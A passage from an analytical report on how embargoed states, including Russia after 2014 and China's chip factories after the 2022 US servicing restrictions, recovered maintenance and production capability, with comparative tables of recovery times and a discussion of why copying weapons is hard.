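Russia's existing ships and helicopters still needed parts and overhauls for their Ukrainian engines. It is unclear who has done this work on the warships since 2014. Even the five newest frigates with Ukrainian turbines will have needed it as their engines aged. Saturn is the obvious candidate because it now makes a turbine of similar power, but that experience would not give it Zorya-Mashproekt's drawings or service records.

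Klimov was in a better position to support helicopters because it had designed both the VK-2500 and the older TV3-117. Russia still listed 777 transport helicopters of the Mi-8 family in 2025, down from 788 in 2022. Connolly expects Russia to keep large numbers flying through repeated overhauls, helped by plentiful Soviet-era spare parts. Engine repair must therefore be continuing on a large scale, though the figures do not measure how many of the listed helicopters can fly on a given day.

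### After 2022

By February 2022, Russia had spent eight years learning to make Ukrainian engines at home, often with Western machines. When it invaded the rest of Ukraine that month, Western governments also cut off machine tools and electronics. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80 per cent had probably arrived before the invasion, which would mean that roughly 280 came later, despite the sanctions. The older machines matter more, and they can keep cutting metal for years, although their owners can no longer rely on the makers for spare parts, software and repairs.

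China has become Russia's main foreign source of help. Connolly finds that Russian factories use mid-range Chinese machine tools to make missiles, gun barrels and vehicle parts, often less precisely than Western machines would. He also cites an Estonian intelligence estimate that about 80 per cent of the foreign components reaching Russia pass through China. When Russian engineers cannot obtain a military-grade part, they increasingly redesign the weapon to use a consumer one. A cheap chip that sometimes fails may be acceptable in an attack drone that flies once, but it is more dangerous in the digital controls of a helicopter engine. It is unclear where Klimov gets the electronics for its engine controls.

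Iran sold Russia its Shahed drones and then helped Russian factories make them. Connolly considers the method more important than the technology, because the Iranians had developed a simple design that a country under sanctions could build in large numbers from parts available on the world market. Estonian intelligence estimated that Russia could make up to 2,700 such drones a month in 2025.

According to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin's Plans for Import Substitution Are Collapsing* (2026), the Russian government aims to reach 70 to 90 per cent "technological independence" in strategic sectors by 2030, but its economy ministry internally rates shipbuilding at only 30 per cent. A Ukrainian agency has an obvious interest in publishing such a figure, and it is unclear how the ministry calculated it. But the Financial Times' *Russia struggles to shake reliance on foreign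 technology imports* also describes a Russian document that acknowledges critical dependence on imported machinery and drone technology.

Russian companies also complain of shortages. In a survey by the country's main business association, 45 per cent of companies reported a high demand for Russian equivalents of foreign machine tools and equipment, and another 7 per cent called their situation critical, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia Has Officially Failed Its Plan for Technological Independence* (2026). Aris (2026), in *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions*, reports that state support and wartime orders have rapidly increased Russian output of machine tools. Even rapid growth can leave half the factories short, especially of the most precise machines. The shortages look worse in electronics. In November 2025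 Baikal Electronics, a Russian processor designer, abandoned a project because it could not get enough chips, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports*.

Connolly judges that, overall, Russia has restored the quantity of its weapons without improving their quality. Deliveries of Su-34 strike aircraft rose from about 10 in 2022 to between 18 and 20 in 2025, which helped replace heavy losses. For fighters, he considers engines, avionics and radars a greater constraint than airframes. He writes that even frigates "appear to remain challenging", more than five years after Zvezda's gearbox passed its trials.

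Much of the rest of Russia's recovery depends on using up Soviet-era equipment. The number of D-30 howitzers in storage fell from 4,400 in 2022 to 2,200 in 2025, partly because workers were taking their barrels for guns at the front. New barrels require the same machine tools and skilled workers as new guns. Aircraft may be short of parts too without any change in the published totals, since a directory can list an aircraft as active even if it spends most of its time in a hangar waiting for parts.

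## China's chip factories without foreign service engineers

China now supplies Russia with machine tools, but its own chip factories depend on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to service their machines in China's most advanced factories. Dutch and Japanese companies still service theirs, so China has lost only part of its manufacturer support. In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering a bill that would remove much of the rest.

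### What toolmakers do after the sale

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Deposition tools add thin layers of material to a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on it, and etching tools cut those patterns into the material. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply many of the other tools.

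Toolmakers station engineers full time in their customers' factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes them doing preventive maintenance, calibrating tools and replacing parts. The laser in a lithography machine, for example, eventually wears out. ASML also provides software updates. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 study by Gregory Allen, reports that before October 2022 toolmakers also helped Chinese customers plan factories, train staff and solve production problems, and sometimes developed manufacturing processes for them under contract.

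Calibration matters most for advanced chips, because a machine that drifts out of adjustment may spoil them while still being good enough for older kinds. ASML's best machines in China are immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water. The most common, the NXT:1980i, has a resolution of 38 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). To make finer patterns, factories expose the same layer of the chip several times, and each exposure has to line up with the last. Patterns from different NXT:1980i machines match to within 2.5 nanometres.

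Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that small errors in alignment, temperature or vibration reduce the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer. Factories can test chips and throw away the bad ones, so poor maintenance costs them money, whereas in an air force it can kill a pilot. Yield measures lost support more directly than the number of aircraft in service does, although chipmakers seldom publish it.

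### The withdrawal from Yangtze Memory

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China and barred American citizens from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence. Within a week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to pull staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Many of those staff had helped YMTC fine-tune its manufacturing.

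KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to their tools, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, which relays a report from The Wall Street Journal. The Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support* adds that suppliers stopped supporting machines already in place and stopped installing new ones for the time being. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that the sales ban covered equipment for memory chips with 128 or more layers of cells.

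Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* described a wider withdrawal from Chinese plants. S&P Global reported that KLA had stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips. Applied Materials expected the rules to reduce its sales that quarter by about $400 million.

YMTC also lost some of its own staff when it asked American employees in core technical posts to leave, according to Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*, which cites the Financial Times. A senior engineer quoted by Fudzilla said some of them had been key to the company's breakthroughs. The research firm TrendForce warned in *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) that the company's attempt to catch up with foreign rivals might fail.

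That warning now looks too pessimistic. One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled components. The company had been preparing since 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers had worked full time to remove American technology. By November 2026, YMTC and another memory maker, CXMT, had stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A company that could not keep its existing lines running would have had little reason to buy so many machines. Allen concludes, however, that American controls reversed some of China's progress in this kind of memory, perhaps only temporarily.

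It is unclear who has maintained YMTC's American machines since 2022. In December of that year, Lam was laying off staff in China who had served two Chinese memory makers, according to Yuan, a reporter for JW Insights. These engineers knew the machines and needed work, so they were obvious hires for the factories. But there is no public count of how many the factories hired, and no record of how often the machines have broken down.

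### What ASML could still do

The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the better immersion machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to the NXT:1980i. Japan also tightened its export rules. Neither country stopped its companies from servicing machines already in China. In April 2024 the US government asked the Dutch to end such servicing, as PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* reported, but ASML was still doing it in late 2026.

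China's best-known success is weak evidence of what a chip factory can do without manufacturer support. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, but SMIC made the chip on ASML machines that ASML could still maintain. "7-nanometre" names a generation of chips that foreign factories had introduced about five years earlier. American controls had aimed to keep SMIC from making anything more advanced than 10 nanometres, and CSIS called the chip a legitimate breakthrough.

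### Machines that China kept running

Chinese factories responded to the controls by buying foreign machines while they could. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that favours stricter controls, estimates that they imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, more than half of them in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but notes that ASML's accounts cannot confirm the yearly figures. ASML reported that China accounted for 41 per cent of its machine sales in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025.

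Chinese chipmakers bought some of these machines for later use. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, said their Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the machines and spare parts they had ordered. South Africa had similarly bought new Mirages just before its embargo became mandatory. Stockpiles delay shortages, but a lithography machine running day and night uses up parts much faster than a fighter in peacetime.

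Nobody knows how long the machines would last without ASML. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the machines would stop working within a year, and IO+ reports that yields would fall within 12 to 18 months. But ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers locally and also use Chinese subcontractors. If the companies left, the factories could hire the same people at higher salaries. Iran could not do this when its American advisers went home in 1979. China would still lose the specialists whom ASML sends from the Netherlands for some repairs.

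Getting parts would be a bigger problem than replacing the engineers. The lasers in lithography machines usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements, and unauthorised firms already sell parts made from leaked designs. ChinaTalk describes this trade as rampant but does not establish whether the copies last as long as the originals or keep an advanced machine within its tolerances.

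### Machines that China replaced

Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in etching and deposition. The stockbroker Bernstein estimated that they supplied 31 per cent of the dry etching equipment and 27 per cent of the deposition equipment China bought in 2025, according to CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a second CSIS study, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, gives 40 per cent for both, and much higher figures for chip-making equipment as a whole.

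| Year | Chinese share of equipment sales in China: Bernstein | Allen's study for CSIS | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's study for CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 10% | – | 10 to 15% before the controls |
| 2023 | 15% | 9.6% | – |
| 2024 | 16% | – | 25% |
| 2025 | 21% | – | 35% |
| 2026 | Over 25% | – | – |

Bernstein's figures are the best guide to the trend because they come from one firm and cover most of the period. They show the Chinese share rising by only one percentage point in 2024, when factories were rushing to buy foreign machines, and by about five points in each of the next two years. Shivakumar and his co-authors write that China has passed its official target of 30 per cent, but they think the recent gains probably come from equipment for older kinds of chip. In the 2015 plan that Allen quotes, the target applied to equipment for fairly advanced chips, of 20 to 14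 nanometres, so China may not have met it.

Lithography is much further behind. The 2015 plan called for Chinese immersion machines before 2025. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started making them (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). The company had absorbed teams from two older lithography firms. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas China is thought to have bought 89 machines of a single ASML model, the NXT:1980i, in 2025.

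Aishengna's machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies said that earlier reports of Chinese progress on immersion machines had proved false. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told CNA that running such complex machines around the clock for a year is very difficult. The first deliveries would therefore show only that China can build the machine. A better test would be a year of commercial production, with Chinese engineers making the repairs.

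### The machine China still could not make

ASML is the only company that makes lithography machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength lets them print finer patterns. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a closely guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. They finished it in early 2025, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

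The team included former ASML engineers. They reverse-engineered parts of ASML's EUV machines and bought older components second-hand, while the wider programme salvaged parts from used ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. Some came from online auctions. Huawei coordinated the companies and state research institutes involved, under a Communist Party commission. Allen also notes a 2023 Dutch newspaper report that a former ASML employee who stole company secrets was working for Huawei.

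The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One obstacle is the mirrors that focus the light. ASML's mirrors come from the German company Carl Zeiss, which takes months to make and align them. A Chinese institute in Changchun had passed EUV light through a working optical system, but its mirrors were less accurate and less consistent than Zeiss's.

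The light source is also a problem. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed one that produced 15 watts, far too little for commercial chipmaking. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. It is unclear whether the start-up is part of the Shenzhen project. Langdao Silex claims that 90 per cent of the device is made in China, but that figure is as hard to interpret as Iran's claims of self-sufficiency.

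In June 2026 the US government told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. Gilli and colleagues argue that a complete machine would speed up Chinese work on individual components and reveal some of ASML's design choices, but would not give China ASML's experience of making the parts work together, its supplier relationships or its ability to maintain the machine. Israel faced a similar gap when it worked from stolen engine documents.

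### Did the controls slow China down?

American and allied controls have held back China's most advanced chips. In Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an early December 2026 article opposing a servicing ban, David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. The article also reports an estimate by industry insiders that yields are about 40 per cent when factories make advanced chips on older lithography machines, compared with the usual 80. At those rates, a Chinese factory has to process twice as many wafers to get as many chips of the same size. Even Shivakumar and his co-authors, who emphasise how the controls have backfired, accept that China has had trouble getting beyond 7 nanometres.

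According to official figures, China's chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, after several years of growth. The fall is poor evidence for the effect of the October rules, which applied for less than three months of that year. The controls also did not stop China from expanding its production of older chips. It now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics.

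Shivakumar and his co-authors argue that the controls also helped Chinese toolmakers by changing what customers wanted. For decades the government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and equipment, but they had mostly preferred better foreign products. The threat of being cut off gave them their own reason to buy locally. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* likewise finds that Chinese factories are redesigning their production lines to avoid American tools. New customers bring toolmakers revenue, and daily use in factories helps them find faults in their machines.

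Allen agrees that the controls made China more eager to replace foreign tools but doubts that they sped up its progress. The government had set targets for replacing them in 2015, three years before the first major controls. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* quotes a US official as saying that even before October 2022, China's effort was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten. Allen also found that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before the 2022 controls and has grown somewhat more slowly since. China made some of its fastest progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no controls. The 2022 rules also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and experts.

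Chinese companies have gained a large share of the market in etching and deposition, where American suppliers withdrew from advanced plants, and very little in lithography, where ASML kept selling and servicing machines. This pattern fits the idea that losing a supplier speeds up substitution, but lithography machines are also much harder to make, so the comparison does not prove it. The controls probably sped up purchases of Chinese tools, especially for older chips, while delaying the most advanced chips. There is less evidence that they made Chinese tools improve faster than government subsidies alone would have.

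### The attempt to ban servicing

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chip-making equipment. It named five Chinese companies, including SMIC, YMTC and Huawei, and would restrict servicing and technical support at all their factories, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the restrictions would cover spare parts for machines these companies already own.

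An early draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would have had the United States ask allies to deny every licence to service machines at the listed factories. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is slightly softer. It would require toolmakers to get a licence for all servicing at key factories, with officials expected to refuse in most cases, and would expire after five years. Allies would have 240 days to comply before the United States imposed the rules itself by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American technology.

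The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April, but neither chamber had passed it by early December. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch government opposed the act and preferred to decide on licences case by case. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing in November (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China had also adopted decrees threatening foreign companies that break contracts to comply with sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both the American and Chinese governments.

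Triolo has described two likely effects of a ban. In 2024 he said that ending service would "inexorably degrade" the machines, leaving their owners to keep them going as long as they could. In 2026 he said that forcing ASML to withdraw its engineers would give China's own lithography work "a huge shot in the arm". The degradation would probably come first, since the 25 machines Aishengna plans by the end of 2027 could replace only a small part of a fleet of more than 300. But the ban could also give Aishengna the access to ASML's staff and technology that it most lacks. A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times expects that ASML's machines would pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

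## How long recovery took and what decided it

The table gives the number of years from the cut-off to each stage of recovery in the seven cases. "Est." marks an estimate, and "no date" marks a stage that the state probably reached, but at an unknown time. The last column gives the position as of the latest evidence, because India, Russia and China may still close some of their remaining gaps.

| Country | Cut-off | Preparation began | Years from cut-off to each stage | Outside helpers | Not recovered |
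|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1967 | 1953 | Overhaul: already in place; first rebuilt Centurions: 1 (est.); copied fighter: 4; upgraded fighter: 8 | French and American companies, a Swiss engineer, later the US government | A fighter of its own design in service; an engine of its own |
| South Africa | 1977 (voluntary from 1963) | 1961 to 1965 | Overhaul: no date; upgraded tanks: 0; gun in production: 5; upgraded fighter: 9 | Israel, and suppliers in France and elsewhere | A new fighter; engines without foreign parts (est.) |
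| Iran | 1979 | Mid-1970s (est.) | Overhaul of some equipment: 8 (est.); upgraded fighter prototype: 26 at most; copied fighter engine: 37 | China, several other states, smugglers | New modern airframes; a documented safety record |
| Iraq | 1990 | 1970s (est.) | Overhaul: no date; missile with salvaged and imported engines: 12 (est.) | Companies in Russia and eastern Europe | Engine production; working air defences |
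| India | 1998 | 1992 to 1993 | Flight software ready for first flight: under 3; new flight computer: nearly 26 | American suppliers again from 2002 | A fighter engine; flight-control actuators (as of 2015) |
| Russia | 2014 | 2008 for helicopter engines, 2017 for the frigate gearbox | Helicopter engines in small numbers: 2; tested gearbox: over 6; frigate in the fleet: over 9 | China, for machine tools and components | Support for older Ukrainian ship turbines (no evidence either way) |
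| China | 2022 (American servicing only) | 2015 | About 30 per cent of etching and deposition tools: 3; immersion lithography machine in production: nearly 4, unproven | Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, which still service their machines | An extreme ultraviolet machine that makes chips |

India recovered about three times as fast as South Africa, counting from the cut-off. The pattern is clearer when counting from the start of preparation, with Israel's Kfir and South Africa's Cheetah each taking over 20 years, and India's flight software and Klimov's helicopter engine taking eight or nine. Israel and South Africa had to build up an aircraft industry first, while India and Klimov were each working on a single system. Iran was the slowest, taking up to 30 years to get from its first licence agreements to an upgraded fighter. During that time it lost its American advisers and purged many of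 its own officers.

The table is better for comparing kinds of task than for ranking countries, because the stages represent different levels of achievement. Klimov's engines in 2016 covered a fifth of Russia's annual need, and the Cheetah needed Israeli help.

### What made recovery faster or slower

Seven cases are too few to separate the possible causes statistically, especially because several causes changed together. Comparisons within one country are more useful because the government and the date of the embargo are the same.

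The best evidence that earlier licensed production helps comes from South Africa, where Atlas upgraded a fighter it had already assembled under licence. Israel fits this pattern less well. It fielded the Nesher within four years despite having little such experience, though it may have used French-built airframes.

The value of technical data is clearest in Russia. Klimov held the drawings for its engine and recovered years before Zvezda, which had to develop a new gearbox. Data alone does not seem to have been enough in South Africa. Atlas had assembled the Atar engine under licence and probably held much of its documentation, but the air force still took engines out of its newer fighters to power the Cheetah. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives a Soviet example. An American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but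 Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

Israel's help saved South Africa a great deal of work, because Israel had a similar fighter, the Kfir, that South Africa could borrow from for its Cheetah. India had no such helper, since nobody else flew its new fighter and no other air force could have tested the software for it. India still reached a first flight in under three years, but it had already done five years of joint work with an American company.

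Those who help an embargoed state are hard to count because they hide their involvement. In *Arms Imports in the Wake of Embargoes*, Bove and Bohmelt (2021) studied imports of major weapons by 164 countries between 1960 and 2018. After a mandatory embargo began, the target's direct imports fell and its neighbours' imports rose. Some of those weapons may then have crossed into the embargoed state, but a neighbour might also buy arms because it fears the war next door. The import figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

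Iraq is the strongest evidence that money helps recovery, because its missile work revived as its oil revenue returned, while the arms embargo was still in force. Money has not been enough for China, which still has no extreme ultraviolet machine that can make chips, although it is by far the richest buyer among the seven and has some of ASML's former engineers.

War can speed recovery or hinder it. In Israel it revealed faults quickly and gave engineers a reason to set other work aside. After rushing out extra armour for the Merkava in 1997, Israel Military Industries designed a package for an older tank in 11 weeks. According to DeVore, the new armour stopped every attack for the next eight years. Trophy, a more complicated radar-guided system that shoots down incoming missiles, took much longer. Rafael began work on it in 1995, and the first battalion equipped with it deployed in 2010.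 The 2006 war in Lebanon hurried Trophy into production, but only because Rafael had already been developing it for eleven years. In Iran war hindered recovery, because in 2025 and 2026 its enemies bombed the plants that supported its aircraft.

The complexity of the equipment is the explanation that best fits South Africa's record. The country modified tanks almost at once, needed nine years for a fighter, and may never have made a complete jet engine. But a simpler part can arrive last if work on it starts late, as happened with the gearbox for Russia's frigate.

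Relevant experience before the cut-off is the best supported of these causes. Licensed production and technical data helped mainly where the same engineers had already used them on similar work. Funding determined whether those engineers could work at all, and the complexity of the equipment limited what they could do. Israel, South Africa, Iraq and India all continued to depend on engines that foreigners had designed or made, however well they did in other areas. War and outside helpers changed the speed of particular projects, but their effects varied too much to support a general rule.

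### Whether embargoes create arms industries

An embargo meant to weaken a state's forces may also give its government a reason to build an arms industry. Berwaldt and da Silva tested this by comparing four middle-income countries between 1945 and 2018. The United Nations embargoed South Africa, the United States alone embargoed India and Turkey, and nobody embargoed Brazil. They conclude that governments start moving resources into arms production as soon as an embargo begins, or even when they hear rumours of one.

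Turkey is the closest match to the cases in the table. It stopped trying to make its own weapons after it joined NATO in 1952 and gained access to modern Western equipment. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey against intervening in Cyprus. Turkey intervened anyway in 1974, and the American embargo of 1975 exposed weaknesses in how its forces bought and maintained equipment. Turkey had about as much warning as South Africa but prepared much less. It responded to the embargo by closing American bases and supporting private arms companies, and in the 1980s it gained know-how through joint ventures with American firms. Its later Altay tank still depended on German and Austrian parts for its engine and transmission.

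Brazil is the most useful comparison because it built an arms industry without being under an embargo. It has exported rocket launchers since 1983, and its aircraft maker, Embraer, gained much of its know-how through offsets, deals in which a foreign seller agrees to share work or technology. But Brazil's experience does not show whether South Africa's industry would have grown as fast without an embargo.

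The comparison's main weakness is that Berwaldt and da Silva did not measure recovery times. They also chose countries from a SIPRI dataset on arms industries from 2002 to 2018, which leaves out industries that had collapsed earlier. For India, they examined the embargoes of 1965 and 1971 but not the sanctions that interrupted its fighter program in 1998. Their text also misdates South Africa's mandatory embargo to 1974, which shortens the country's warning from fourteen years to eleven. Their table gives the correct year, 1977.

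Neta Crawford examined the South African embargo in more depth in a 1999 book on sanctions, partly by talking to officers who had served under it. In Berwaldt and da Silva's summary of her argument, an arms embargo is supposed to reduce a state's military effectiveness by denying it materials and technology. But it can also encourage the state to put civilian technology to military use, prompt new inventions and protect young arms companies from foreign competition. Crawford adds that this definition of an embargo's purpose leaves unclear how to judge success.

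Her account explains why a government might see benefits in being cut off. But South Africa was an unusual target because it had a long warning and many willing sellers. With only one country's history, we cannot separate the effect of the embargo from those of the war in Angola and of a government that already wanted to make its own weapons.

DeVore asks, more narrowly, why a small arms industry is worth keeping if it can never make a country self-sufficient. He argues that its upgrades give partial security against an embargo and that it can also adapt weapons quickly in wartime. He studied Israel's ground forces in detail, using French and American diplomatic documents, then checked his conclusions against South Africa and Iraq. He chose Israel because its arms workforce and defence budget were close to the average for 30 medium-sized arms producers.

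The cases in the table mostly support DeVore's claim about upgrades. Israel's Centurions, South Africa's Olifants and Iran's helicopters all remained useful after their makers stopped supporting them. But the security they provided was temporary, and DeVore notes that newer Soviet weapons increasingly outmatched South Africa's upgraded tanks and fighters. His best evidence also concerns tanks, which need less specialised support than aircraft. Because he picked only states that had both an arms industry and a recent war, his study cannot show how many embargoed states lacked the means to upgrade anything.

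### Why copying is hard

Gilli and Gilli compared Germany's imitation of HMS *Dreadnought*, a revolutionary British battleship of 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany caught up in three to five years, but China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the American one twenty years after China began work. The comparison tested the common belief that theft and global trade have made weapons easier to copy. If that were right, China should have found copying easier, because it had faster economic growth, more foreign investment and far more stolen information than Germany.

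The study attributes the difficulty of copying to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows much faster than the number of parts. A state that copies such aircraft therefore needs what the study calls absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past projects that let it use foreign knowledge.

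In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli rejected critics' frequent claim that a determined government will find a way. He said that China had been developing fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests. That was the situation in 2019, and a delay of decades does not prove permanent failure. Gilli accepted that imitation remained possible but thought it had become much harder.

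A second objection, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), is that the study contains little about the arms trade as a way of spreading technology. This matters because embargoed states often bought complete systems, kits or engineers' services instead of working from drawings. Two cases are also a narrow basis for a theory covering more than a century, particularly when one is a ship and the other an aircraft.

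The study concerns states trying to match the world's best weapons, whereas most embargoed states first want to keep old ones working. Its findings therefore apply more directly to South Africa's cancelled fighter than to Iran's repair shops. But they suggest that future recoveries will be slower. Iran has kept some of its F-4s flying for over forty years partly because they are simple by modern standards. An air force that lost support for an F-35 would have to maintain millions of lines of software as well as the engine.

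In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers. They argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because anyone who tried to make them again would partly have to reinvent them, even with the old documents.

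According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Gilli and Gilli describe a more recent case, in which the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. It failed in the 1990s and again in 2005 because few records survived and almost all the experts had left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million, even though the United States had invented the process and was not under embargo.

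The main evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they produced a design. That suggests that general scientific training can replace more of the designers' private knowledge than MacKenzie and Spinardi imply. But the three did not have to build the bomb, and most embargoed states got stuck at manufacturing. India's engineers, for example, wrote their own flight software but still imported the actuators.

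### Safety compared with performance

The evidence on safety is much thinner than the evidence on performance, and its quality varies greatly from case to case.

| Country | Best evidence on safety | Compared with performance | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Fewer penetrations and casualties per tank hit in 1982 than in 1973 | Slower: better guns and engines came years before better armour | Good for tanks, poor for aircraft |
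| South Africa | Replacement of fatigued parts; retirement of worn-out patrol aircraft | Similar for airframes, unknown for engines | Weak, with no accident record |
| Iran | At least 20 reported crashes from technical failures, 2003 to 2020 | Probably slower | Weak, with no flying hours |
| Iraq | None | Unknown | None |
| India | Almost 5,000 flights without a major accident | Returned together, with imported parts | Fairly good, though from people who ran the programme |
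| Russia | Chinese civil certification of one helicopter engine | Unknown | Weak |
| China | Yields of advanced chips about half the usual level | Slower, if yield stands in for safety | An estimate by industry insiders |

Safety probably returned more slowly than performance in most places, but India is an exception. Its engineers could not fly the aircraft until they trusted the software, so a minimum of safety had to come first. In the other countries, pilots and crews could use a machine long before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

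Performance is also easier to demonstrate than reliability. One flight can show that an aircraft reaches its top speed, while a rare fault may stay hidden for years. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that means one failure in every thousand flights, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 test flights would reveal no failure. An air force making 10,000 flights a year could expect about ten.

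Some parts of safety returned faster than others. Crew protection was often the easiest to restore, because a state could buy it or test it directly. Israel fitted British ejection seats to the Nesher, and its engineers learned from each attack on Israeli tanks whether the armour worked. States could also stop unsafe flying themselves. South Africa and India, for example, did not need a manufacturer's permission to ground aircraft.

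Finding rare faults was much harder. There is no clear evidence that any embargoed air force could trace suspect parts and warn about them as General Electric did after the O'Hare fire. Each had only its own small fleet to learn from, and information about other countries' accidents came late or through unofficial contacts, if at all. This may be the hardest part of manufacturer support to recover, but military secrecy could also explain the lack of evidence.

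### Missing cases, official claims and cost

The seven cases probably make recovery look more common than it is. Researchers study South Africa and Iran because both produced aircraft that could be photographed and debated. A state whose fleet deteriorated leaves much less to write about. DeVore counts more than 60 states with some kind of arms industry, but he left out many because their industries were tiny. Those states would have had the least chance of replacing a manufacturer.

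Embargoes that work quickly are missing from the sample too. If a government gives way within a year and the suppliers return, it never has to build an overhaul plant, so the cases long enough to study are those in which the government was stubborn, rich or well connected enough to hold out. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because it includes some of the hardest projects in engineering, such as fighter engines and lithography machines. A state that only wanted to keep its trucks running would recover faster than the table suggests.

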